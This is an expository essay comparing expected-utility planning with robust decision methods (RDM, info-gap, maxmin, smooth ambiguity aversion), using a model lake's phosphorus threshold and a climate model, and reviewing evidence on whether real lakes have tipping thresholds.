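The lake equation has the same form as in Peterson and colleagues' study, with B = 0.2, r = 0.25 and a natural inflow that averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The town gains 1 for each unit of phosphorus it releases, loses 10 in every murky year, and loses a smaller amount when it has to cut its releases. The discount rate is 3 percent. In the exercise, the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and evidence from nearby lakes suggests about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.138.

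If the town releases nothing, a murky lake settles at (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8, or about 0.44. The town can therefore undo a collapse only if the threshold is above that level.

The town learns by taking a reading of the threshold each year. The error of the reading depends on how far the phosphorus level X is below the true threshold C:

error = 0.05 · exp[((C − X)/0.1)²]

The standard deviation of the error in the town's readings is 0.05 when the lake is at the threshold, about 0.14 when it is 0.1 below, 2.7 when it is 0.2 below, and 400 when it is 0.3 below. Since the threshold is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, a reading with a standard deviation of 2.7 is worthless, and the town learns almost nothing until the lake is close to tipping. The town combines each reading with its current estimate of the threshold, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

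A strategy in this study is a rule with three numbers: the first release, the largest yearly increase and a safety margin S. While the lake is clear, the town raises its release step by step toward

0.8 · (estimated threshold) − 0.1 − 0.04·S

Strategy A has the highest expected utility if the town fully trusts the scientific evidence. Its release starts at 0.31 and rises by up to 0.027 a year, with a margin of 2.8. If the estimated threshold is 0.8, the town would gradually raise its release to 0.43. Under the cautious strategy G, the release starts at 0.01 and rises by up to 0.01 a year, with a margin of 5.8. At the same estimated threshold, it would reach 0.31.

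The exercise simulates each strategy 100 times over a century and reports the average discounted utility:

| Strategy | True threshold 0.3 | True threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −310.81 | 15.24 |
| G | −17.38 | 7.27 |

If the threshold is 0.3, the regret of choosing A over G is 293.43. If it is 0.9, the regret of choosing G over A is 7.98.

A's loss is so large because its first release, 0.31, raises the lake from 0.125 to about 0.44 within a year. That is far above a threshold of 0.3, and recycling then keeps it there. A loss of 10 in every year after the first adds up to about 315 after discounting, which is almost all of A's loss. Learning cannot help, because the lake tips before the town can act on its readings. G's average of −17 means that the cautious strategy also loses the lake in some runs.

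These figures are approximate. The exercise uses guesses for G's three numbers, based on a figure in the original paper. It also reports errors in the paper's table of parameters and fails to reproduce all of Lempert and Collins's results. It caps the error of the readings at 0.1, so the town learns a good deal even from a clean lake. But the code treats the error as a standard deviation when it draws a reading and as a variance when it updates the estimate, which makes the town give its readings too little weight.

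### Three meanings of robustness

Lempert and Collins define robustness in three ways. The first is to trade some of the best possible performance for less sensitivity to assumptions. The town calculates a weighted average of two regrets,

V = z·(regret if the best estimate is right) + (1 − z)·(regret in the worst case)

and picks the strategy with the lowest V. The weight z expresses the town's trust in the evidence, and z/(1 − z) gives the odds that the evidence is right. With the figures from the exercise, V is (1 − z)·293.43 for A and z·7.98 for G. The two are equal at odds of about 37 to 1, so the town should choose A only if it is more than 97 percent sure that the threshold is 0.9 and not 0.3.

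Almost all of A's loss comes from the charge of 10 a year for a murky lake, so halving that charge would roughly halve the odds, to about 18 to 1.

The second meaning of robustness is satisficing, or performing acceptably, over a wide range of futures. Lempert and Collins accept a regret of up to 12. Across the exercise's seven thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, plan A exceeds this limit at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, while plan G stays within it at all seven. The town needs no probabilities for this test.

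The third meaning is keeping options open. Strategy G does this by starting with low releases, which the town can raise later. Within a year, a town that starts with A loses the option of a clear lake if the threshold is below about 0.44.

Lempert and Collins found that similar strategies were the most robust under all three definitions. They argue that these methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle, the idea of limiting a risky activity before its harm is proven, and avoid some of its shortcomings. The agreement is reassuring for this lake, where a low first release reduces the worst regret, passes the satisficing test and preserves the town's options. Where the cautious choice is itself hard to reverse, such as building a large dam against drought, the most robust strategy could depend on the definition.

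### A climate threshold

McInerney and colleagues made a similar comparison with DICE, a widely used model of the world economy and climate. They added a threshold beyond which the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north permanently shuts down. Four factors are uncertain: how strongly the climate warms, how fast the economy reduces its carbon use, how much damage a shutdown does, and whether the circulation is sensitive to warming at all. Combining eleven values for each of the first three factors with two for the last gives 2,662 equally likely states of the world.

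A planner who maximizes expected utility cuts emissions by about 15 percent in 2015 and 40 percent in 2100. The threshold hardly affects this plan. A planner who considers only the worst 1 percent of outcomes cuts emissions by more than 20 percent in 2015 and about 80 percent in 2100.

McInerney and colleagues then traced a curve of compromises between these two planners. They scaled utility so that outcomes without any climate policy range from 0 to 100. Along the curve, expected utility varies only between about 86 and 89, while average utility in the worst 1 percent of outcomes varies between about 45 and 65. Most of the improvement in the worst cases requires little loss of expected utility, but at the far end of the curve a small further improvement requires a relatively large loss. A planner can use the curve to choose a compromise before that point.

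The analysis also considers a planner who learns in 2075 whether the circulation is sensitive to warming. This information barely changes the expected-utility plan or the worst-case plan. The expected-utility planner is not worried about the threshold, and the worst-case planner cuts emissions heavily anyway, because the worst outcomes come mainly from a climate that warms strongly. A planner between these two extremes would gain the equivalent of about 20 percent of the world's output in 2005, or 12 trillion dollars. This planner would use the information to decide whether to continue steep cuts.

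McInerney and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about thresholds than the lake studies, because the potential for strong warming, rather than the shutdown, produces most of the difference between the plans. They also assigned the probabilities for three of the four factors by judgment, so different judgments would move the curve.

### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, ranks strategies by local satisficing, that is, by how wrong a best estimate can be before a strategy fails. With a best estimate of 0.02 for the model lake's natural inflow, the town can compare steady releases of 0.01 and 0.02 at several requirements:

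| Required yearly utility | Largest error for release 0.01 | Largest error for release 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0120 | 0.0064 |
| 0.003 | 0.0046 | 0.0064 |
| 0.005 | fails at the estimate | 0.0052 |

The more utility the town requires, the less error it can tolerate. The lower release is more robust at a requirement of 0.002, but the higher one is more robust at 0.003. An info-gap analyst would show the town the whole table and let it decide how much utility to require. Like the domain criterion, however, the table doesn't account for how large each failure is.

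Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied info-gap analysis and RDM to the same choice among greenhouse gas emission paths, with an uncertain climate threshold and the chance to learn about it. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Both replace a single forecast with a set of possible futures, but they differ in the order of their steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use imprecise probabilities. Unlike RDM, info-gap analysis needs a best estimate and a performance requirement at the start.

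Sniedovich argues that info-gap robustness is a worst-case rule applied to the neighborhood of the estimate. If uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be far from the truth, and a strategy's performance near the estimate is little guide to its performance elsewhere. In the lake example, lowering the best estimate from 0.02 to 0.01 would increase every error in the first two rows of the table by 0.01 and leave the ranking unchanged. But when several factors are uncertain, such as the inflow and the removal rate b, a different estimate can change the ranking. An analyst who uses info-gap for a lake like this should at least repeat the calculation from several starting estimates.

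The criticism applies less to RDM because its analysts sample the whole range of futures, although their results then depend on that range.

### Where the options decide the result

The robust plans in these studies all release less phosphorus, or cut emissions sooner, than the expected-utility plan. The utility they give up varies a good deal. Strategy G yields about half as much utility as A if the threshold is high, while McInerney and colleagues' planner gives up a few points out of a hundred.

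Expected-utility planners also hold back when they assign the threshold enough probability, as the planners of Brozović and Schlenker and of Polasky and colleagues do. Strategy A is bold because the town's evidence makes a low threshold very unlikely. Under a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.138, limited to the range from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance of a threshold below 0.44 is about half a percent. Odds of 37 to 1 correspond to a chance of about 2.6 percent, so the choice between A and G depends roughly on whether the chance of a very low threshold is half a percent or 3 percent. Data from a few neighboring lakes could hardly settle that.

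The results depend on which strategies are compared as much as on the probabilities. The course exercise compares only A and G, but the town could also release nothing. That would give it zero utility at either threshold, since natural inflow alone keeps the lake near 0.125. Adding this option changes two of the results above.

At a threshold of 0.3, releasing nothing beats G by 17.38, more than the acceptable regret of 12. G then passes the satisficing test at six of the seven thresholds instead of all seven, although its own results have not changed.

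The odds change as well:

| Odds that the threshold is 0.9 rather than 0.3 | Best of A, G and no release | Best if G is not available |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4 to 1 | No release | No release |
| 2.4 to 1 up to 20 to 1 | G | No release |
| 20 to 1 up to 37 to 1 | G | A |
| Above 37 to 1 | A | A |

Without G, a town with odds of 25 to 1 would choose A, because the only alternative is to give up all income from releases. With G available, a town with the same odds would choose G. This agrees with Lempert and Collins's conclusion that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough.

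McInerney and colleagues say that their planner's options are also limited because the model leaves out carbon capture and storage. They expect that adding it would improve both expected utility and the worst outcomes. The effect on the gap between the two kinds of plan would depend on the technology's cost, which they describe as deeply uncertain.

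## Does robustness compete with expected utility?

Singh and colleagues conclude from the lake study that planning by expected utility fails, because the MEU strategy tips the lake whenever natural inflow averages 0.03. But their comparison combines three differences. The MEU search optimized one goal, while the search that found the compromise optimized five. The MEU search used one inflow distribution, and the stress test used nine. MEU also ranks strategies by an average, while the stress test counts the states in which a strategy meets every requirement.

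### Goals, distributions and rules

The utility strategy from the five-goal search pushes the lake past its threshold in the same 30,000 states as the MEU strategy, so searching with five goals did not by itself protect the lake. The extra goals helped by adding the compromise strategy to the candidates.

The number of inflow distributions in the search explains much more. The MEU search used only inflows that average 0.02, which in effect assigned an average of 0.03 a probability of zero. A third of the states in the stress test had that average, and any decision rule can do badly in states its user has ruled out.

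Robustness and expected utility differ less than they seem to, because the share of states that a strategy passes is also an average. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted in 1972 that an early measure of robustness gives the same ranking as expected utility with equal weights, if utility is 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 for any other.

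Singh and colleagues did not test a planner who has one goal and averages utility over all nine distributions, but the simple payoff table for steady releases shows roughly what that planner would do.

### The probability that changes the choice

Suppose the town chooses between releases of 0.01 and 0.02. It gives an inflow of 0.03 the probability p and an inflow of 0.02 the remaining probability. The expected yearly utilities are

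EU(0.01) = 0.0033·(1 − p) + 0.0024·p

EU(0.02) = 0.0064·(1 − p) − 0.324·p

Releasing 0.01 and releasing 0.02 have equal expected utility when 0.0031·(1 − p) = 0.3264·p, which gives p = 0.0031 / 0.3295, or about 0.9 percent. Below that probability an expected-utility planner releases 0.02, and above it the planner releases 0.01.

The break-even probability from the table is somewhat low because the table leaves out the five decades the lake takes to tip. Over a discounted century, releasing 0.02 instead of 0.01 gains about 0.14 if the inflow is 0.02 and loses about 2.6 if it is 0.03, so the break-even probability of the higher inflow is about 5 percent.

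A similar estimate is possible for the strategies in the lake study. At baseline, the MEU strategy's expected utility is about 0.14 higher than the compromise's. If inflow averages 0.03, the lake turns murky before year 20 under the MEU strategy, and the town then loses about 0.3 in utility a year, or roughly 7 in total after discounting. The compromise therefore has the higher expected utility once the probability of an average of 0.03 is above about 2 percent.

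With equal weights on the nine distributions, that average has a probability of one third, far above all of these figures. A planner who averaged over the nine distributions would therefore also be cautious, except perhaps in the last five years. The losses at an inflow of 0.03 are evidence against relying on the baseline distribution, but not much evidence for or against maximizing expected utility.

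### Why the parties might refuse to average

This is the Bayesian reply to the lake study. A Bayesian expresses every uncertainty as a probability and revises that probability as evidence comes in. The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but defenders of robustness can object to it on other grounds.

The parties may not accept any one average. Suppose a farmer gives the inflow of 0.03 a probability of 0.05 percent and an angler gives it 10 percent. The plain average is 5 percent, which is above the 0.9 percent figure, so the town should release 0.01. Another standard method takes the geometric average of the two probabilities for each inflow and rescales the results to add up to 1. It gives 0.7 percent, so the town should release 0.02. The town's decision depends on how it combines the two opinions, even though both residents maximize expected utility. McInerney and colleagues note that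 combining distributions from different sources typically takes strong assumptions, and that analysts often just pick one distribution.

The choice can also depend on a probability that nobody can defend, since few records could show whether the chance of a wet century is 0.5 percent or 2 percent. If the town assumes 0.5 percent when 2 percent would be right, it releases 0.02 and loses about 0.0035 a year on average, slightly more than the cautious release would have earned. The loss from the opposite mistake is about 0.0015. McInerney and colleagues describe such MEU plans as sitting on a narrow peak of utility with a deep valley around it. A plan on a lower but broader peak does slightly worse if the estimate is right and much better if it is slightly wrong.

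A Bayesian planner who is unsure whether the probability is 0.5 or 2 percent can average the two to get 1.25 percent. That is above the break-even probability, so the planner maximizes expected utility by choosing the cautious release of 0.01.

Finally, utility may leave out what some residents value. Singh and colleagues cite work showing that value functions omit ecosystem changes that do not affect them directly, such as the loss of a species. The town's utility includes only income and phosphorus. A Bayesian could add a term for species, but the residents would have to agree on its weight. This would be a reason to keep several goals even if the town knew the inflow.

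### What Savage's axioms say

The statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility its best-known defense in 1954. He started from a person's preferences between acts, where each act leads to some outcome in every state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet seven conditions behaves like someone who assigns one probability to every event and one utility to every outcome, and who maximizes expected utility. These are the main conditions in plain words:

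- The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- If two acts lead to the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome makes no difference to the choice between them.
- How the person ranks two outcomes does not depend on the state in which they occur.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

The condition about shared outcomes is called the sure-thing principle. Suppose two release schedules lead to the same murky lake, with the same utility, if the inflow is 0.03. The town should then choose between them by their results at 0.01 and 0.02, however bad the murky lake would be.

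Savage derived probabilities from people's choices, without assuming that people know them. A town that meets his conditions and prefers 0.01 to 0.02 acts as though p were above the break-even probability, even if no resident has named a figure. This is a strong answer to a planner who says the probabilities are unknown. It is weaker when the parties disagree, because the conditions describe the preferences of one person. Even if three residents each satisfy all the conditions, their majority votes can still rank A over B, B over C, and C over A.

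### Ellsberg's choices

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that break these conditions. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person draws one ball and can win $100 on one of four bets:

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
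| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, but no probabilities fit both choices. Preferring A to B implies that black is less likely than red. C and D add a win on yellow to A and B, so preferring D to C implies that black is more likely than red. These choices break the sure-thing principle, because changing the result for yellow, which is the same for both bets in each pair, changes which bet people prefer.

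Ellsberg put these choices to leading decision theorists, and several, including Savage, kept their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms. Ellsberg concluded that such behavior is deliberate and orderly, and that in situations he called ambiguous, many people act as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the many experiments that followed.

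Singh and colleagues cite this aversion to ambiguity as a limitation of MEU. The aversion shows that MEU describes many people poorly, but not that those people choose well. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that they do not. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet someone takes. The first plan is to take A on heads and D on tails, the two bets most people prefer. The second is to take B on heads and C on tails. Whatever ball is drawn, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give an even chance of $100. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C should apparently prefer the first plan, although the two plans are equally good. Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem by removing the unknown odds that made B and C unattractive.

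### Maxmin expected utility and smooth ambiguity aversion

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) weakened Savage's conditions enough to allow Ellsberg's choices. Their rule, maxmin expected utility, uses a set P of probability distributions. It finds each act's lowest expected utility over the set and chooses the act whose lowest value is highest:

maximize over x: min over p in P of Σₛ p(s)·u(x,s)

For the urn, the lowest chances of winning are 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D, so the rule picks A over B and D over C. The rule is the same as MEU if P contains only one distribution, and the same as the worst-case rule if P contains every possible distribution.

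The town could use this rule without agreeing on p. If the residents agreed only that p lies between 0 and 2 percent, the town would release 0.01, because at 2 percent that release has an expected utility of 0.0033, while a release of 0.02 has −0.0002. If the upper limit were 0.5 percent, it would release 0.02. The choice changes when the upper limit passes 0.9 percent, so the residents would have to defend an upper limit instead of a single estimate of p.

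Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives the most extreme distribution too much influence. A policy that does far better under every moderate distribution can lose to one that does slightly better under the most extreme one.

Smooth ambiguity aversion, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), takes all the distributions into account:

maximize over x: Σₖ μ(k)·φ(EU(x,k))

Here k indexes the distributions, μ(k) is the weight on distribution k, and EU(x,k) is the expected utility of act x under that distribution. The function φ rises ever more slowly, so a gain in expected utility under one distribution doesn't fully make up for an equal loss under another.

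Suppose two experts have equal weight, and one puts p at 0 and the other at 1.5 percent. With φ(v) = −exp(−v/c), a smaller c means a stronger aversion to ambiguity. The table gives the certain utility that each rule treats as equally good:

| Rule | Release 0.01 | Release 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the average p of 0.75% | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |
| Smooth, c = 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Smooth, c = 0.002 | 0.0033 | 0.0027 |
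| Maxmin | 0.0033 | 0.0014 |

The town switches to the cautious release when c falls below about 0.005. The town can express a degree of caution between MEU and maxmin, but it must supply weights for the experts and a value for c. Residents who could not agree on p are unlikely to agree more easily on these.

### Refusing free information

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behavior most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information.

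The urn shows how the aversion to information arises. A person who uses maxmin holds bet D. After the draw, a friend who has seen the ball offers to say whether it is yellow, and lets the person swap D for C after hearing the answer. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not yellow, the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3 and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1, so the person prefers to bet on red and swaps D for C.

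Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. The person made a plan and drops it after hearing one of the two answers they knew were possible. At the start, listening to the friend amounts to holding C, whose lowest chance of winning is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for D. Someone who foresees the swap would therefore pay the friend to keep quiet. An expected-utility planner never has a reason to do that, because free information can't lower expected utility. A town that depends on measurements of its lake should take this objection seriously.

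One answer is to choose a complete plan at the start and keep to it. The release rules from direct policy search suit this approach because the town chooses the whole rule in advance. But a later town council may not keep to the rule.

Some theorists instead enlarge the set of distributions until the choices before and after the news agree. For the urn, the enlarged set combines every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the other balls. The person is then consistent, but the enlarged set ignores the known fact that exactly sixty balls are black or yellow, so the lowest chance for D falls from 2/3 to 0.

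Others reject the charge of absurdity. They say that inventing a probability to stay consistent does not make a person's beliefs better founded. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, describe the debate as hot and note that several leading authors replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein. Information also does not always have a low value under cautious rules. In McInerney and colleagues' climate model, it was worth more under the rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes than under MEU.

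The objection does not apply to the measure used in the lake study, which averages over states with equal weights. These weights behave like probabilities, so a planner who drops the states that new evidence rules out stays consistent. For example, a person who gave every mix of black and yellow balls the same weight would treat black as being as likely as red, and so be indifferent between A and B and between C and D.

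### A norm of choice or an aid to analysis

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice. They argue that decision makers should ask what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. They add that trying to maximize utility may be self-deceptive when probabilities are too uncertain.

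The philosopher John Broome gives the opposite advice for climate policy. He grants that the evidence does not settle the probabilities, but still tells planners to "do your best with probabilities and values" and maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad see why people resist this, since a policy that is best under the planner's best-guess probabilities can be catastrophic in expectation under others that the evidence does not exclude.

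But they also find a problem in the case for robustness. To say that a policy does badly under *most* of the admissible distributions, a planner needs a measure over those distributions. If that measure is a probability, an old argument of Savage's applies. The probabilities average the distributions into a single one, as the nine equal weights do for the lake, and the planner is back to maximizing expected utility.

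Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that the measure is a probability only if exactly one of the distributions is correct. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, belief should be equally vague. On this view, the whole set of distributions represents that belief, and no single member is the true one. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure that this will persuade people, since planners often speak of "unknown" probabilities, as though a correct one existed. They also concede that the reply doesn't help an analyst who counts states of the world, because exactly one state will occur. The lake study counts states, so the objection applies to it in this stronger form.

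They then ask why a robust plan should be good enough, rather than best, in many cases. They compare the distributions to voters. Suppose a bold release schedule is best under 60 of 100 distributions and a cautious one is best under the other 40. If the analyst splits the bold schedule into two versions, each best under 30 distributions, the cautious one wins with 40. Under approval voting, each distribution counts toward every schedule that is acceptable under it, so both bold versions keep their support. This matters for MORDM because a search can return hundreds of similar schedules.

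The argument works only if the requirements do not depend on the list of options. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject requirements based on regret, which are common in RDM. For example, Lempert and Collins's cautious strategy fails a regret limit at one tipping threshold when the town adds the option of releasing nothing. Singh and colleagues' requirements also depend on the options, because they based their limits on utility and phosphorus on the strategies they had found. A different search could have led to different requirements, and different strategies could have met them.

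Mogensen and Thorstad leave the matter open. Even if approval voting is better than counting first places, other voting methods that need no requirement may be better still.

A later paper, *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, instead treats RDM, info-gap analysis and scenario planning as heuristics, or practical procedures for reaching good decisions. These methods leave out relevant information. Info-gap analysis, for instance, does not consider how badly a plan fails. The methods also prescribe how to build a model and look for options, which a theory of right choice need not do. On this view, a planner can accept expected utility as the standard of a right decision and still use RDM to reach one. The planner might do so because a full Bayesian model costs too much, because reputable consultants refuse to build one, or because a complicated model fitted to scarce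 data would predict worse than a simple one.

Treating robust decision making (RDM) as a heuristic removes most of its conflict with expected utility, but this gives RDM little support in the lake study. The stress test already supplies the simulations needed to average over nine distributions, so calculating expected utility takes little extra computation. The argument is stronger for cases like London's flood defenses, where engineers must plan for a century and climate models cannot yet give reliable local forecasts. Even there, a heuristic needs evidence that it works, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet observed the long-run results of plans made with these methods.

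Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that these methods contribute by helping people construct the table of acts, states and consequences that decision theory starts from. In one example, analysts of Boston's water supply began with a requirement that the reservoirs meet all demand in 95 percent of years. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the reservoirs to fail that requirement. Climate scientists had to judge only how likely those conditions were, rather than forecast the whole climate.

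The work can be divided the same way for the lake. In a stress test, a steady release of 0.02 becomes unsafe when natural inflow exceeds about 0.026. The town can then ask a hydrologist for the probability that average inflow is above that level and compare it with the break-even probability.

### Probability judgments in the choice of scenarios

Choosing which states to list involves judging their probability, even if nobody assigns a number. An analyst who stops at an average inflow of 0.03 has treated 0.04 as too unlikely to matter. Under the worst-case rule, listing 0.03 has the same effect on the choice between releases of 0.01 and 0.02 as giving it a probability above 0.9 percent, and leaving it out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Setting the success requirement can also involve judging how seriously to take a particular state. If a schedule tips the lake in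 1 state out of 25, a town that requires success in 95 percent of states accepts it, and a town that requires success in every state rejects it.

Defenders of robustness can reply that these judgments are coarser and so easier to agree on. The farmer who puts p at 0.05 percent and the angler who puts it at 10 percent might both agree that an inflow of 0.03 belongs on the list. But that agreement doesn't settle the choice, because if the town applies the worst-case rule, the farmer can fairly complain that the town is acting as though the angler's probability were correct.

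Defenders can add that an analyst can rerun the test with another list and show the difference. A Bayesian can do the same with another value of p, as RDM analysts have done. Robalino and Lempert (2000) varied the probabilities of high climate damage and of an economy that departs from classical assumptions, and found that a carbon tax combined with technology subsidies is better than a tax alone when both probabilities are moderate or large.

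If everyone's probability lies on the same side of the break-even point, the town has nothing to argue about. The farmer and the angler are on opposite sides, so they would have to bargain, vote or find a better option. One is available if the town can measure phosphorus every year. The single-curve release rule described earlier settles at these yearly utilities, using the same lake equation:

| Plan | Inflow 0.01 | Inflow 0.02 | Inflow 0.03 |
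|---|---|---|---|
| Release 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.0033 | 0.0024 |
| Release 0.02 | 0.0073 | 0.0064 | −0.324 |
| Release rule | 0.0108 | 0.0071 | 0.0030 |

The rule does better than both steady releases at every listed inflow, so expected utility with any value of p, maxmin and minimax regret all rank it above them. Whatever yearly utility is required, the rule meets the requirement in at least as many states as either steady release. The farmer and the angler can therefore both accept the rule without agreeing on p, provided the farmer can tolerate a release that falls as soon as phosphorus rises.

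## From the model lake to real ecosystems

The lake studies favor cautious plans because their model has a tipping threshold built in. In a lake without one, a town that releases too much phosphorus can cut back and get clear water again, so a cautious plan mostly costs the town income. A planner therefore needs to know whether real lakes and other ecosystems have such thresholds.

### Evidence for a threshold

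In *Eutrophication Thresholds*, Carpenter, Foley and Turner describe how phosphorus is recycled from sediment in real lakes, which become eutrophic at one level of phosphorus input and clear only when input falls to a lower level.

*Probabilistic Estimate of a Threshold for Eutrophication* (Carpenter and Lathrop, 2008) estimated the eutrophication thresholds of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 30 years of phosphorus budgets. It fitted a recycling model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of parameter values, favoring those that fit the data well. Each set implies its own thresholds or none, so together the sets give a probability distribution. The estimated probability that the lake has no threshold was 3.4 percent. In the lake equation with q = 2, having no threshold corresponds to a removal rate b above about 0.65.

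The 3.4 percent figure depends on the lake model. The calculation compares parameter values within that one model, so it cannot show whether a different model would fit better.

The distributions were wide even though the Mendota record is among the best in the world. Carpenter and Lathrop still support phosphorus targets near or below the lowest inputs of the 30 years, because higher inputs risk a lasting murky state and lower inputs might bring lasting clear water.

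Carpenter and colleagues also found that Mendota's two thresholds are rather close together. The model lake with b = 0.42 never recovers once it tips. With b = 0.6, it tips when constant inflow exceeds 0.102 and clears when inflow falls below 0.090, a cut of only 12 percent. If Mendota resembles the lake with b = 0.6, a mistake there would be much easier to reverse than in the 2015 study. Mendota has improved quickly after droughts, but Carpenter and colleagues warn that this resilience may not last.

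A lake's slow recovery does not by itself show that it has a threshold. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) reports on a model of Lake Mendota in which phosphorus stored in farm soils keeps washing into the lake for centuries. The city of Madison banned phosphorus in lawn products in 2004, but a 2025 paper, *Seasonal Stratification Drives Bioaccumulation of Pelagic Mercury Sources in Eutrophic Lakes*, still describes dense algal blooms every summer. Phosphorus from the soil would keep a lake murky even if the lake had no threshold. In the lake equation, this phosphorus is an inflow that the town cannot quickly reduce, so an analyst has to measure it before concluding that a lake has tipped.

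Experiments on whole lakes give more direct evidence. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, argues that only multi-year whole-lake experiments and case histories of recovery are reliable guides to policy. His reason is that tests in bottles and small enclosures leave out the slow exchange with the sediment. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review from 2026, describes an experiment in which Carpenter's team gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web shifted. It also describes a lake whose sediment record shows years of flickering between clear and murky water before the lake stayed murky. These cases show that lakes can change abruptly, but the Wisconsin shift came from adding fish, so it doesn't show that phosphorus would have the same effect.

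### Evidence against a general pattern

*Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022) describes a synthesis, led by one of its co-authors, of 36 meta-analyses covering about 4,600 studies of environmental change. The synthesis found little statistical evidence of thresholds. Its team concluded that thresholds may exist but are hard to detect, and that undetectable thresholds are a poor basis for policy.

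Pooling data from many lakes can hide real thresholds. Five model lakes with removal rates of 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 tip at total inflows of about 0.016, 0.023, 0.032, 0.042 and 0.054, respectively. Each lake shifts abruptly from clear to murky, but the share of murky lakes rises in five steps over a wide range of inflows. With some random variation, their average condition appears to decline gradually. The individual lakes would still form two clusters, clear and murky, unless measurement error blurred them.

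Published case studies are biased in the opposite direction. Norberg and colleagues point out that journals readily accept a single clear example of a new theory, while a noisy result that shows its limits is harder to publish. Estimating how common abrupt shifts are therefore requires knowing their share of all relevant cases, not just having a long list of examples.

Some ecologists disagree with the synthesis. *Special feature*, an introduction to a set of papers on long-term records, cites multiple past ecosystem reorganizations that short studies would miss. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* calls threshold responses common, and notes that some ecosystems absorb substantial disturbance without a proportional loss of function. Both papers rely on selected examples, so they show that thresholds occur but not how often.

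*Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether shallow lakes, the standard example of an ecosystem with two states, actually have two. The study used 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes in Denmark and the northeastern United States, all with a mean depth under three metres, and compared the nutrients in each lake with its chlorophyll, a measure of algae. If lakes had two states, averaging over several years should leave two separate clouds of points, and a single line would fit them no better than it fit the single-year data. If lakes had one state, the yearly variation should cancel out and the fit should improve.

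The table gives the share of the variation in chlorophyll that phosphorus explained. Each row compares single years and averages for the same lakes.

| Years averaged | Lakes | Single years | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 203 | 64% | 72% |
| 3 | 142 | 68% | 78% |
| 4 | 124 | 63% | 75% |
| 5 | 99 | 70% | 83% |

Averaging improved the fit, and the points did not separate into two groups. Davidson and colleagues ran the same tests on simulated lakes with and without two states, and the results for the real lakes matched those for the lakes simulated without them.

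This is strong evidence against the theory in Scheffer's *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (2001) that water plants or algae can each dominate at the same nutrient level. It is weaker evidence against the threshold in the lake equation, which concerns how much phosphorus builds up in the water at a given inflow. Recycling could make a lake's phosphorus jump even if its algae followed the phosphorus closely. Davidson and colleagues did not test this possibility, but they cite studies in which lakes responded gradually to cuts in phosphorus input, with delays of 10 to 15 years for fish and plants. Lake Mendota is also not a shallow lake, with a mean depth of 12 metres.

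A town should not count on a warning either. Carpenter and Brock had proposed that growing fluctuations in phosphorus could reveal an approaching threshold. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* examined nine long lake records and found that most such signals performed poorly. It also found that many accepted regime shifts did not meet the criteria for a critical transition, in which a system crosses a threshold between two stable states.

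### Planning when the threshold is in doubt

Analysts can treat whether a threshold exists as another uncertain factor. The wider tests of the lake problem sampled b only up to 0.45, so they included only irreversible lakes. Extending the range to 0.7 or more would add lakes that recover after a moderate cut in pollution and lakes that never tip.

Suppose natural inflow is 0.03 and the town is choosing between steady releases of 0.01 and 0.02. With b = 0.42, the higher release tips the lake. With b = 0.7, there is no threshold, and the higher release yields 0.0075 a year versus 0.0037 for the lower. Over a century, with discounting, the extra income is about 0.16 and the loss from tipping is about 2.6. A planner who maximizes expected utility will therefore choose the lower release if the probability of a threshold is above about 6 percent.

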